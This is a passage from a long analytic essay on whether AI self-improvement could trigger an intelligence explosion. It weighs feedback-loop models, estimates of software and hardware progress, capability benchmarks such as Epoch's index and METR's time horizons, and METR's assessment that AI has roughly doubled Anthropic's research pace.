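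The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly. Halving both λ and β in the first example would leave r at 1.2, but each doubling would take only about 3% less time than the last.

### What the formula leaves out

Nobody expects efficiency to become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says that a model like this can fit part of the path well and then stop working as efficiency approaches some limit. If efficiency levelled off after a trillionfold gain, the growth up to that point would still have been an explosion.

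The time needed for each round of improvement may limit growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth cannot reach infinity by a finite date unless that time shrinks towards zero. If training a new model always takes three months, the outcome in the bottom row of the table is impossible.

But a fixed training time does not rule out explosive growth. Suppose a company trains four generations in a year, and they are 2, 4, 16 and 256 times as efficient as the generation before them. By the end of the year, efficiency has risen about 33,000-fold. This growth is faster than exponential, although efficiency never becomes infinite.

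The model also assumes that AI researchers become cheaper but no more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something like a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. That seems right if such work succeeds. If it doesn't, a company would have an enormous number of researchers no better than its first ones.

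### Ideas can get harder to find and still come faster

The best-known evidence for a high β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020), which compares progress in several fields with the research effort behind it.

Bloom and colleagues' most famous case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. This growth rate stayed roughly constant from 1971 to 2014, while research effort, measured as spending on chip research divided by the wages of skilled workers, rose 18-fold. By this measure, the productivity of chip research fell by about 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

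These figures, which sceptics often cite as evidence against an intelligence explosion, imply an r of about 5. Research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times over the same period. If chips had been able to do all of the research themselves, and doubling the number of transistors had doubled the research they did, progress would have accelerated enormously, even though each improvement was harder than the last.

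So sceptics must show that ideas get harder to find, and that this happens faster than better technology adds to research effort.

Evidence from the American economy as a whole gives sceptics more support. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort rose about 23-fold after the 1930s, while productivity growth fell by almost half. Their economy-wide estimates imply an r of about a third. Researchers have to estimate from a few years of data whether AI software is more like chips or the rest of the economy.

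### Estimates for AI software

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research group Forethought, compared the pace of software progress in several areas of computing with growth in the number of human researchers. It found that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which suggests that r is above 1.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites Epoch AI's estimates of r, which range from 0.8 to 3.5 for efficiency gains in several domains. Its preferred figure is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated after allowing for other kinds of AI progress and making various adjustments.

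That range is too wide to establish whether self-improvement would speed up or slow down. If the first doubling takes six months and λ is 0.6, efficiency reaches infinity in less than two years when r is 3.6, but each doubling takes almost twice as long as the one before when r is 0.4.

Cunningham and colleagues got an r of about 1 from a simpler calculation. By one estimate, software efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers at the leading companies and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so efficiency has doubled about as often as research effort.

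But other estimates of yearly software progress range from a factor of 1.5, for small models, to a factor of 10. If inputs still triple each year, those figures give an r from 0.4 to 2.1. The inputs are uncertain too, because companies publish little about their research spending and a growing headcount can include many people who do no research.

The estimates also depend on what "software progress" means. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better data, and that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few changes that help more when companies use more computing power.

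Both possibilities could weaken a feedback loop in software. Cunningham and colleagues say that filtering bad material out of the training data seems to give a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about data for later stages of training, which AI might help produce.

Dependence on scale could be a bigger problem. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a better algorithm helps only if the developer also has more computing power. Even brilliant AI researchers would then stop making progress if the number of chips were fixed. But people may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, they might look for different algorithms.

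### Experiments need chips too

Research effort includes computing power as well as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, mostly experiments. A software loop would multiply the researchers without increasing the computing power available for experiments.

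How much this matters depends on how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Take the intermediate case, in which the elasticity of substitution is one. If researchers account for a share s of research costs, doubling their number while chips stay fixed is worth only s doublings of total effort. Acceleration then requires

r > 1/s

By one estimate, researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of developing leading models. At that share, r would have to be above 3 for self-improvement to run away.

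This threshold applies when r counts every input to research, as in Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of about 1. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 is the number of doublings for each doubling of researchers' work alone, so it only needs to exceed 1. Comparing the two figures directly therefore understates how far apart they are.

The intermediate case may be wrong in either direction. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and its two models produced opposite results.

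*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experts disagree partly because nobody has strong evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, and measure how much progress each team makes. This would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

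### Better software, better chips and more chips

Even if the software loop is too weak to accelerate by itself, AI could also help design better chips or build more of them. Forethought estimates how likely each loop would be to accelerate alone if AI and robots did all the work, and how far it could go before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Room for growth in effective computing power |
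|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves software | Months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| AI designs better chips | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| AI and robots build more chips | Years to build factories | 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

Forethought expects AI to take over the loops in this order, because software research is entirely virtual and AI companies already have data on how their own staff do it. The chance of acceleration rises to about 75% with the first two loops together and 90% with all three. These are rough judgments that leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

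The chip-design estimate starts from the high r for hardware, about five doublings of performance per dollar for each doubling of all research inputs. Forethought expects r to be lower for researchers' work alone, and lower still as chips approach physical limits, but thinks it would probably stay above 1.

The chip-production loop can keep going without new ideas. If robots can build everything in the supply chain, including more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots would make growth accelerate, unless raw materials became too hard to get.

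The feedback loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest to start. Forethought describes a gradual scenario in which the software and chip design loops, even together, are too weak to accelerate. AI progress begins at about its 2020–2024 pace, then slowly speeds up as robots build more chip factories, until it is doubling within months. In a bumpier scenario, software progress explodes first but slows down after about a thousandfold gain, and the other loops take over later.

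Cunningham and colleagues explain how a real acceleration could stop like that. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each responsible for half the cost, and AI is good at improving only one. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves. Progress then stalls until AI learns to improve the other.

They also add a loop through revenue. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. The strengths of these loops add up, so a software loop with 60% of the strength needed for acceleration could still produce it together with revenue loops that supplied another 50%. This can happen inside a single company, long before AI has much effect on the whole economy.

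AI progress could be extremely fast even if no self-improvement loop accelerates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the total mental work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Much of this growth comes from companies buying more chips. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow much faster, and the paper predicts a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

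### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad accepts that AI may improve itself for a while, but doubts that growth would stay fast long enough to become an intelligence explosion. He thinks such a striking prediction needs strong evidence, and that its defenders have not supplied it.

Thorstad cites the research on Moore's law as evidence that ideas get harder to find, and also expects bottlenecks and physical limits to slow progress. The figures for chips do not rule out acceleration, but r could change over time. An AI that used up the easy improvements could start with r above 1 and end with r below 1.

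Thorstad also argues that growth in computing power may not bring comparable growth in intelligence. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues showing that exponential growth in computing power has tended to produce only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. So software efficiency could explode while ability rose at a steady pace.

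However, whether progress is steady depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, each 400-point gain in rating multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten. If the player's rating rises at a constant rate, those odds, which are also a reasonable measure of skill, grow exponentially.

Models of an intelligence explosion can also allow for the pattern that Thorstad describes. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from several dozen benchmarks. Each tenfold increase in computing power has added about 15 points to the score. If better software has the same effect as more computing power, whether self-improvement runs away depends on how much extra research each point makes possible.

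### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues calculated that each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for AI progress to accelerate without more chips or more people. A 1% gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points. With r at 1, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by 1% to keep growth steady, which works out to about 15% per point (1% ÷ 0.065).

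They then compared this with a rough estimate of the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% per point, or a bit less than 60% of what the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

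Naam is more pessimistic about the loop. In September 2026 he estimated that it would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". His chart of the loop's strength links to a model from the Elasticity Institute, Cunningham and colleagues' research group.

In their model, if their other numbers are right, Naam's figure of a loop 5 to 10 times too weak means that each point on the index raises research productivity by only 1.5% to 3%. Over 16 points, AI would have made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, instead of four times. That is plausible, since technical workers in one survey Cunningham and colleagues cite reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Gains of that size would make the loop about 4 to 7 times too weak.

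Naam adds that real AI research is harder than the benchmarks suggest, that each gain in ability brings a smaller speed-up, and that companies need exponentially more money and chips to keep up the pace. If so, better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive, even though progress has sped up. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, likewise accepts that AI is improving itself but expects friction to prevent a fast takeoff.

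The main weakness of Naam's estimate as a forecast is that it describes a loop in which people still do much of the work, and the loop could become much stronger as they do less. In the earlier example, research is 80% automated by machines 100 times as fast as people. Making those machines 1% faster speeds up the research by only about 0.04%, because the human part takes nearly all the time. At 99% automation, the same improvement speeds it up by about 0.5%, and at full automation by 1%. So the loop becomes about 26 times stronger as automation rises from 80% to 100%, if nothing else limits it.

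Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is already getting stronger. They point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, two of them wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They saw several bottlenecks that might stop one, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

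The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In an essay that Smith quotes, Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI could not add reliably in 2023 but solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. In both fields, a computer can check many of the answers, so AI can practise thousands of times. Patel also thinks AI already works about ten times as fast as people. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026), he grants that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

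The comparison with mathematics is weakest where experiments need a lot of computing power and time. Checking a proof takes little computing power, whereas testing whether a new training method works on the largest models may take weeks on thousands of chips. Patel's argument is stronger for improvements that researchers can test on small models, as long as the results hold at a larger scale.

Noah Smith, who published Naam's article, called himself agnostic because the case rests on many assumptions. Naam accepts that he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. He also argues that there is no sign of runaway acceleration yet. That is evidence against a loop that is already strong, but it does less to rule out a weak loop that is getting stronger. Even with r at 1.2, progress would speed up by only about 7% with each doubling of efficiency, which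 would be hard to see in a year or two of noisy data.

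## Has progress in AI been smooth so far?

AI progress has been fairly smooth from year to year but bumpier from month to month. The clearest change came in 2024, when the general ability of the leading models began to rise about twice as fast as before. Since then, a few models have arrived several months ahead of the trend. Results in mathematics are the hardest to fit to a trend, because AI went from gold-medal scores in a contest for school students to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about fourteen months.

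### Chess, image recognition and a finer unit

AI Impacts looked for jumps in two well-known AI trends. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates chess programs by their results against each other, and the best program's rating never jumped by more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. Programs overtook the best human players during that period.

The other case was AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-labelling competition in 2012 and persuaded many researchers to switch to neural networks. AI Impacts found that it was less than ten years ahead of trend. The winner's error rate had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 16.4%. On a straight line, its lead was

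(25.8 − 16.4) ÷ 2.4 − 1 ≈ 2.9 years

Two earlier results are very little to base a trend on. But if the estimate is roughly right, AlexNet brought almost three years of extra progress at once, which is too little to count as a discontinuity under a ten-year threshold.

Ten years is too coarse a unit for measuring jumps in a field that changes this quickly, and months are more useful. AlexNet's lead, for example, was about 35 months. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently been rising by about 17 points a year, so a ten-year jump would be about 170 points. The whole gain from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the best models of October 2026 is only about 50 points.

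### The acceleration of 2024

The index can compare models that took different tests. These are some of its record scores:

| Date | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | GLaM | 109 |
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 119 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154 |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 169 |

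Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024. The table shows a similar acceleration, from about 8 points a year before that date to about 17 a year from then until November 2025.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to each of four measures of ability, and checked how well each curve predicted the performance of later models. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined set of mathematics tests.

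The best predictor for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for older kinds of model and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. By the time OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, came out, the record had risen 15 points in about eight months, which would have taken 23 months at the old rate. So o1 was about 15 months ahead of the old trend, although several other models had broken the record along the way.

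The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not trained their models to work under those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress may not have accelerated as much in other areas.

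Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well as the pair of lines, so the data up to April 2026 were not enough to tell whether progress had changed pace once or was still speeding up. Scores since then slightly favour a single change. A straight line through the records of April 2024 and November 2025 predicts a score of 169 for October 2026, the same as the top score that *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that month. The exact match is partly luck, because Epoch AI revises old scores as it adds benchmarks. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) earlier gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166.

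### Time horizons

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. It pays skilled people to complete software tasks and records how long they take, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Because length here means the time a person needs, it is a measure of difficulty, and AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

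METR first estimated that the time horizon of AI models doubled every seven months. Its 2026 revision, which added longer tasks, gave a doubling time of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about three months for models from 2025 alone (*METR Time Horizons*). If the horizon doubles every 3.5 months, it grows roughly tenfold a year.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 5 hours in November, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. That last step is 1.3 doublings in 2.4 months, which is about two months ahead of a trend of doubling every 3.5 months. But at an 80% success rate, Opus 4.6 was roughly on trend, with a horizon of about an hour. Some readers of *METR Time Horizons* thought growth in the 80% horizon had returned to its older, slower pace after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025.

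Models then became too capable for the test to measure reliably. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

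Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's data suggest. Naam compared projections from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. For September 2026, the projection gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes estimated from OpenAI's data.

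A gap in level is not surprising, because METR chose tasks with clear instructions and automatic marking. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did, which is more relevant to the pace of progress. The finding covers only four months at one company, but it suggests that the exponential trend may not carry over to messier work.

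### A sharper break in pretraining loss

The most abrupt recent change is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text before it receives any further training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 models, all tested on the same private sample of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, so it falls more in nine months at the new rate than in five years at the old one.

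Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that improvement in loss sped up fourfold to tenfold, depending on how the trend is fitted, but that two general measures of ability, Epoch AI's index and a similar one from METR, show no such break. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they work through a problem in a long written answer, which loss does not measure.

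The reverse has happened too. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. According to Techkoll, Kaplan says this stage greatly raised index scores while hardly changing loss. So the 2024 acceleration in the index barely appears in loss, just as the 2026 break in loss barely appears in the index.

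The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the break in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving together. If so, the company was catching up, and the fast rate should not last. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was smaller and its loss had not been so flat beforehand. That fits gw's account, although the two companies used different test data.

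### GPT-4's long lead

Many people remember GPT-4 as a leap. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. GPT-4 then led the index for about a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). As of July 2026, the next longest lead was o1's, at just over three months.

GPT-4 was not ahead of trend when it came out. It scored 7 points more than GPT-3.5, which was a year older, and the trend at the time was about 8 points a year. Its lead lasted because progress afterwards was slow. The record rose by less than 2 points in the thirteen months between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.

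The scores are too uncertain to rule out a modest jump. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 between 115 and 133, and GPT-3.5 between 104 and 122. Sempere judged the *Great Eastern* by how long it took anyone to build a bigger ship, and the same method would make GPT-4 about a year early. But that method cannot distinguish a big advance from a slow year for everyone else.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. Its ability to find and exploit security flaws alarmed many people. Until then, Anthropic's models had followed a straight line on the company's own version of the capabilities index, which includes internal tests. Mythos Preview scored about 161, roughly 8 points above Opus 4.6. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, that gain would have taken six months instead of two, so the model was about four months ahead of the trend.

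Anthropic also estimated how much steeper the trend had become, and got very different answers depending on where it placed the bend:

| Bend placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Both fitted lines rise by about 11 points before they reach Mythos Preview, but one takes 4.4 months and the other takes two. Nobody could tell from a single new model whether the next one would continue the steeper line. Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and was back on the old trend, though Anthropic had probably done most of the work on it before Mythos Preview could help.

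There are several possible explanations for the jump:

- **A larger model.** Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A company can bring progress forward with an unusually big training run, but it cannot multiply the size by five every two months.
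- **Catching up.** Anthropic's earlier models had been behind the best on Epoch AI's index. Outside estimates gave Mythos Preview about 161 on that index, and a straight line through the records of April 2024 and November 2025 gives 160 for that month. These estimates are conversions of Anthropic's own scores, so they are not independent evidence.
- **Benchmark tuning.** Anthropic's index probably contains more programming and other long practical tasks than Epoch AI's. The company may have worked hardest on the abilities that its own tests measure.
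- **A real acceleration.** AI may have started to speed up the research that produces better AI. Anthropic said it was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research, without much help from earlier models.

Todd considered a fluke, catching up or an unusually large training run the most likely explanations, but did not rule out the others.

Later models make it less likely that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Anthropic's public models alone could fit that pattern, with the jump at Mythos Preview. Adding the unreleased models in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) makes the recent trend about 1.9 times as steep as the earlier one. Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), redrew the same data in *dprkay's Shortform*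 and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep also fits well. That would match the combination of a jump and a steeper trend that Epoch AI found for reasoning models in 2024.

The later acceleration may even have the same cause as the one in 2024. In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Perhaps Anthropic got its large gains from reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. In that case each company has sped up once, and the field as a whole has not doubled its speed twice. This would explain why the best score on Epoch AI's index was still on its earlier trend in October.

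The effect on computer security was more abrupt than the rise in any of these scores. On a version of the index that covers only cybersecurity, Mythos Preview scored 165, 8 points above OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released the month before, and only 3 above GPT-5.5, released the same month. Yet in June, 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

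### Mathematics

In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow ("Why would you ruin your career?", Live Science, September 2026). About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859.

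A trend line drawn in August 2025 would have predicted the test scores quite well. On Epoch AI's mathematics scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Lee reports a record mathematics score of 170 for GPT-6 Astra, about a year after GPT-5. The two scales may not match exactly, but if they are close, models gained 20 points in fourteen months and then another 20 in roughly the same time. But nobody could have predicted from the trend line that a model scoring around 170 would solve a Millennium Prize problem.

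Extrapolating time horizons would have given a date that was much too late. Suppose the Navier–Stokes problem would take one expert ten years, or 20,000 working hours. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes and doubling every 3.5 months, the 50% horizon would reach 20,000 hours in mid-2029.

But to solve a famous problem, OpenAI needed to succeed only once, not half the time, and a computer could check the proof. Opus 4.6 had an 80% chance of success on one-hour tasks and a 50% chance on twelve-hour tasks, so making a task twelve times as long cut its odds from 4:1 to 1:1. If every further twelvefold increase divides the odds by four again, its chance would fall to 1% only on tasks of about 45,000 hours, or more than twenty working years. METR tested nothing remotely that long, so the figure is worthless as a forecast, but it does show how a model's best results can far exceed what it does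 reliably.

OpenAI also put in far more effort than a benchmark allows. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours is about a hundred years of continuous work. Some of the apparent leap therefore came from running many copies of a model, much as some older records came from an unusual willingness to pay.

Someone who thinks AI progress comes in jumps can reply that ordinary mathematics tests contain only questions with known answers. If models suddenly became able to develop new ideas, their scores on those tests might barely change. The smooth scores are good evidence against a sudden improvement in answering hard exam questions, but weaker evidence against one in original research.

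### Pass marks turn smooth gains into jumps

A test that records only success or failure can make steady progress look sudden. This can happen when a single wrong step fails the whole task and the model's chance of an error at each step halves every year.

| Year | Chance of error per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 78% | 8% |
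| 2 | 1.25% | 88% | 28% |
| 3 | 0.63% | 94% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.31% | 97% | 73% |

In three years, the model goes from almost always failing the long task to succeeding more than half the time, even though its reliability improves at a constant rate. Someone who tested it only in years 0 and 3 would mistake this steady improvement for a breakthrough.

Medals have a similar effect, and games can too. Google DeepMind's system scored 28 out of 42 at the 2024 olympiad, one point short of gold, and its 2025 model scored 35, exactly the gold cutoff that year. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the leading models went from struggling to finish the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model still won only 20%, compared with about 85% for top human players.

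Pass marks can also hide progress. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that neither of the two models then at the top of the index met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. A model could improve a great deal without meeting that standard, and then meet it after one more small improvement.

### Index points have no natural size

Combining many tests smooths out these effects but creates a different problem. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

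score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the scores together. Only the difference between C and D matters, so the zero and the unit are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version of the scale and scores 150 now.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that there is a more basic problem than the choice of unit. The index usually ranks models reliably, but a gain from 120 to 130 may not be the same size as a gain from 160 to 170. The formula assumes they are equal. Stretching the top of the scale would make progress appear to accelerate, even with the same models in the same order.

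Lewis suggests that the 2024 acceleration might come partly from the tests. Benchmarks introduced since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many test the step-by-step reasoning that newer models are good at. METR combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and its trend steepens at about the point where models finish the short set. So the index and the time horizon may both show an acceleration because they share a flaw. WeirdML, a single benchmark, showed no acceleration.

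This explanation is plausible but unproven, because WeirdML also has little early data and tests models under unusual limits. Still, it means the agreement between the index and METR's horizon is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Even on a scale with a real unit, progress close to trend can look like a jump. METR's time horizon rose from 293 minutes with Opus 4.5 to 719 with Opus 4.6. That gain of 426 minutes was larger than all previous gains in AI combined, but it was about two months ahead of trend when measured in doublings.

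Rankings avoid this difficulty, because stretching a scale doesn't change which model is ahead. Between GPT-4 and July 2026, no model led Epoch AI's index for much more than three months. So if any company made a leap in general ability during that time, its rivals soon matched it. The index covers only models that Epoch AI could test, and companies keep some of their best models private.

Testing will also get more expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. If time horizons double every 3.5 months, a model that completes those tasks half the time would be followed within four months by one with a 64-hour horizon.

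## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is already speeding up research at the leading AI companies. The most thorough outside estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, mostly because of AI. But people still choose the problems and judge the results. When researchers gave AI agents a whole research question to answer alone, the agents did the engineering well but the research badly.

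### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Staff from METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their time added up to about two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

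METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR was very unsure of this estimate and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't include uncertainty about the method of analysis, and other methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

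The figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the earlier figures may understate Anthropic's past progress, which would make 1.9 too high, or that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make 1.4 the less reliable number. If Anthropic got its big gains from reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did, as nostalgebraist suggested, some of its acceleration would be catching up, which would also explain the gap.

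*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, an 80% share means that AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. With the 1.4 figure, it would be only about 1.3 times as fast.

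Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR says Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted this analysis too. The finding weakens the case of sceptics who expect chips or experiments to hold research back soon, since METR could look at the company's data on both. However, a bottleneck can be hard to see until the rest of the research process has sped up.

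Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose during the year. In April it said that AI was well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August report that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

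By November Anthropic was telling potential investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI to be a plausible cause of the speedup.

### What a doubling would mean for researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

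A model's ability depends on both software and training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, triple its earlier rate, for the total to double from two units to four. Cotra estimates that software progress has sped up by a factor of 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

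Software progress in turn needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and can partly replace each other,

speed of software progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

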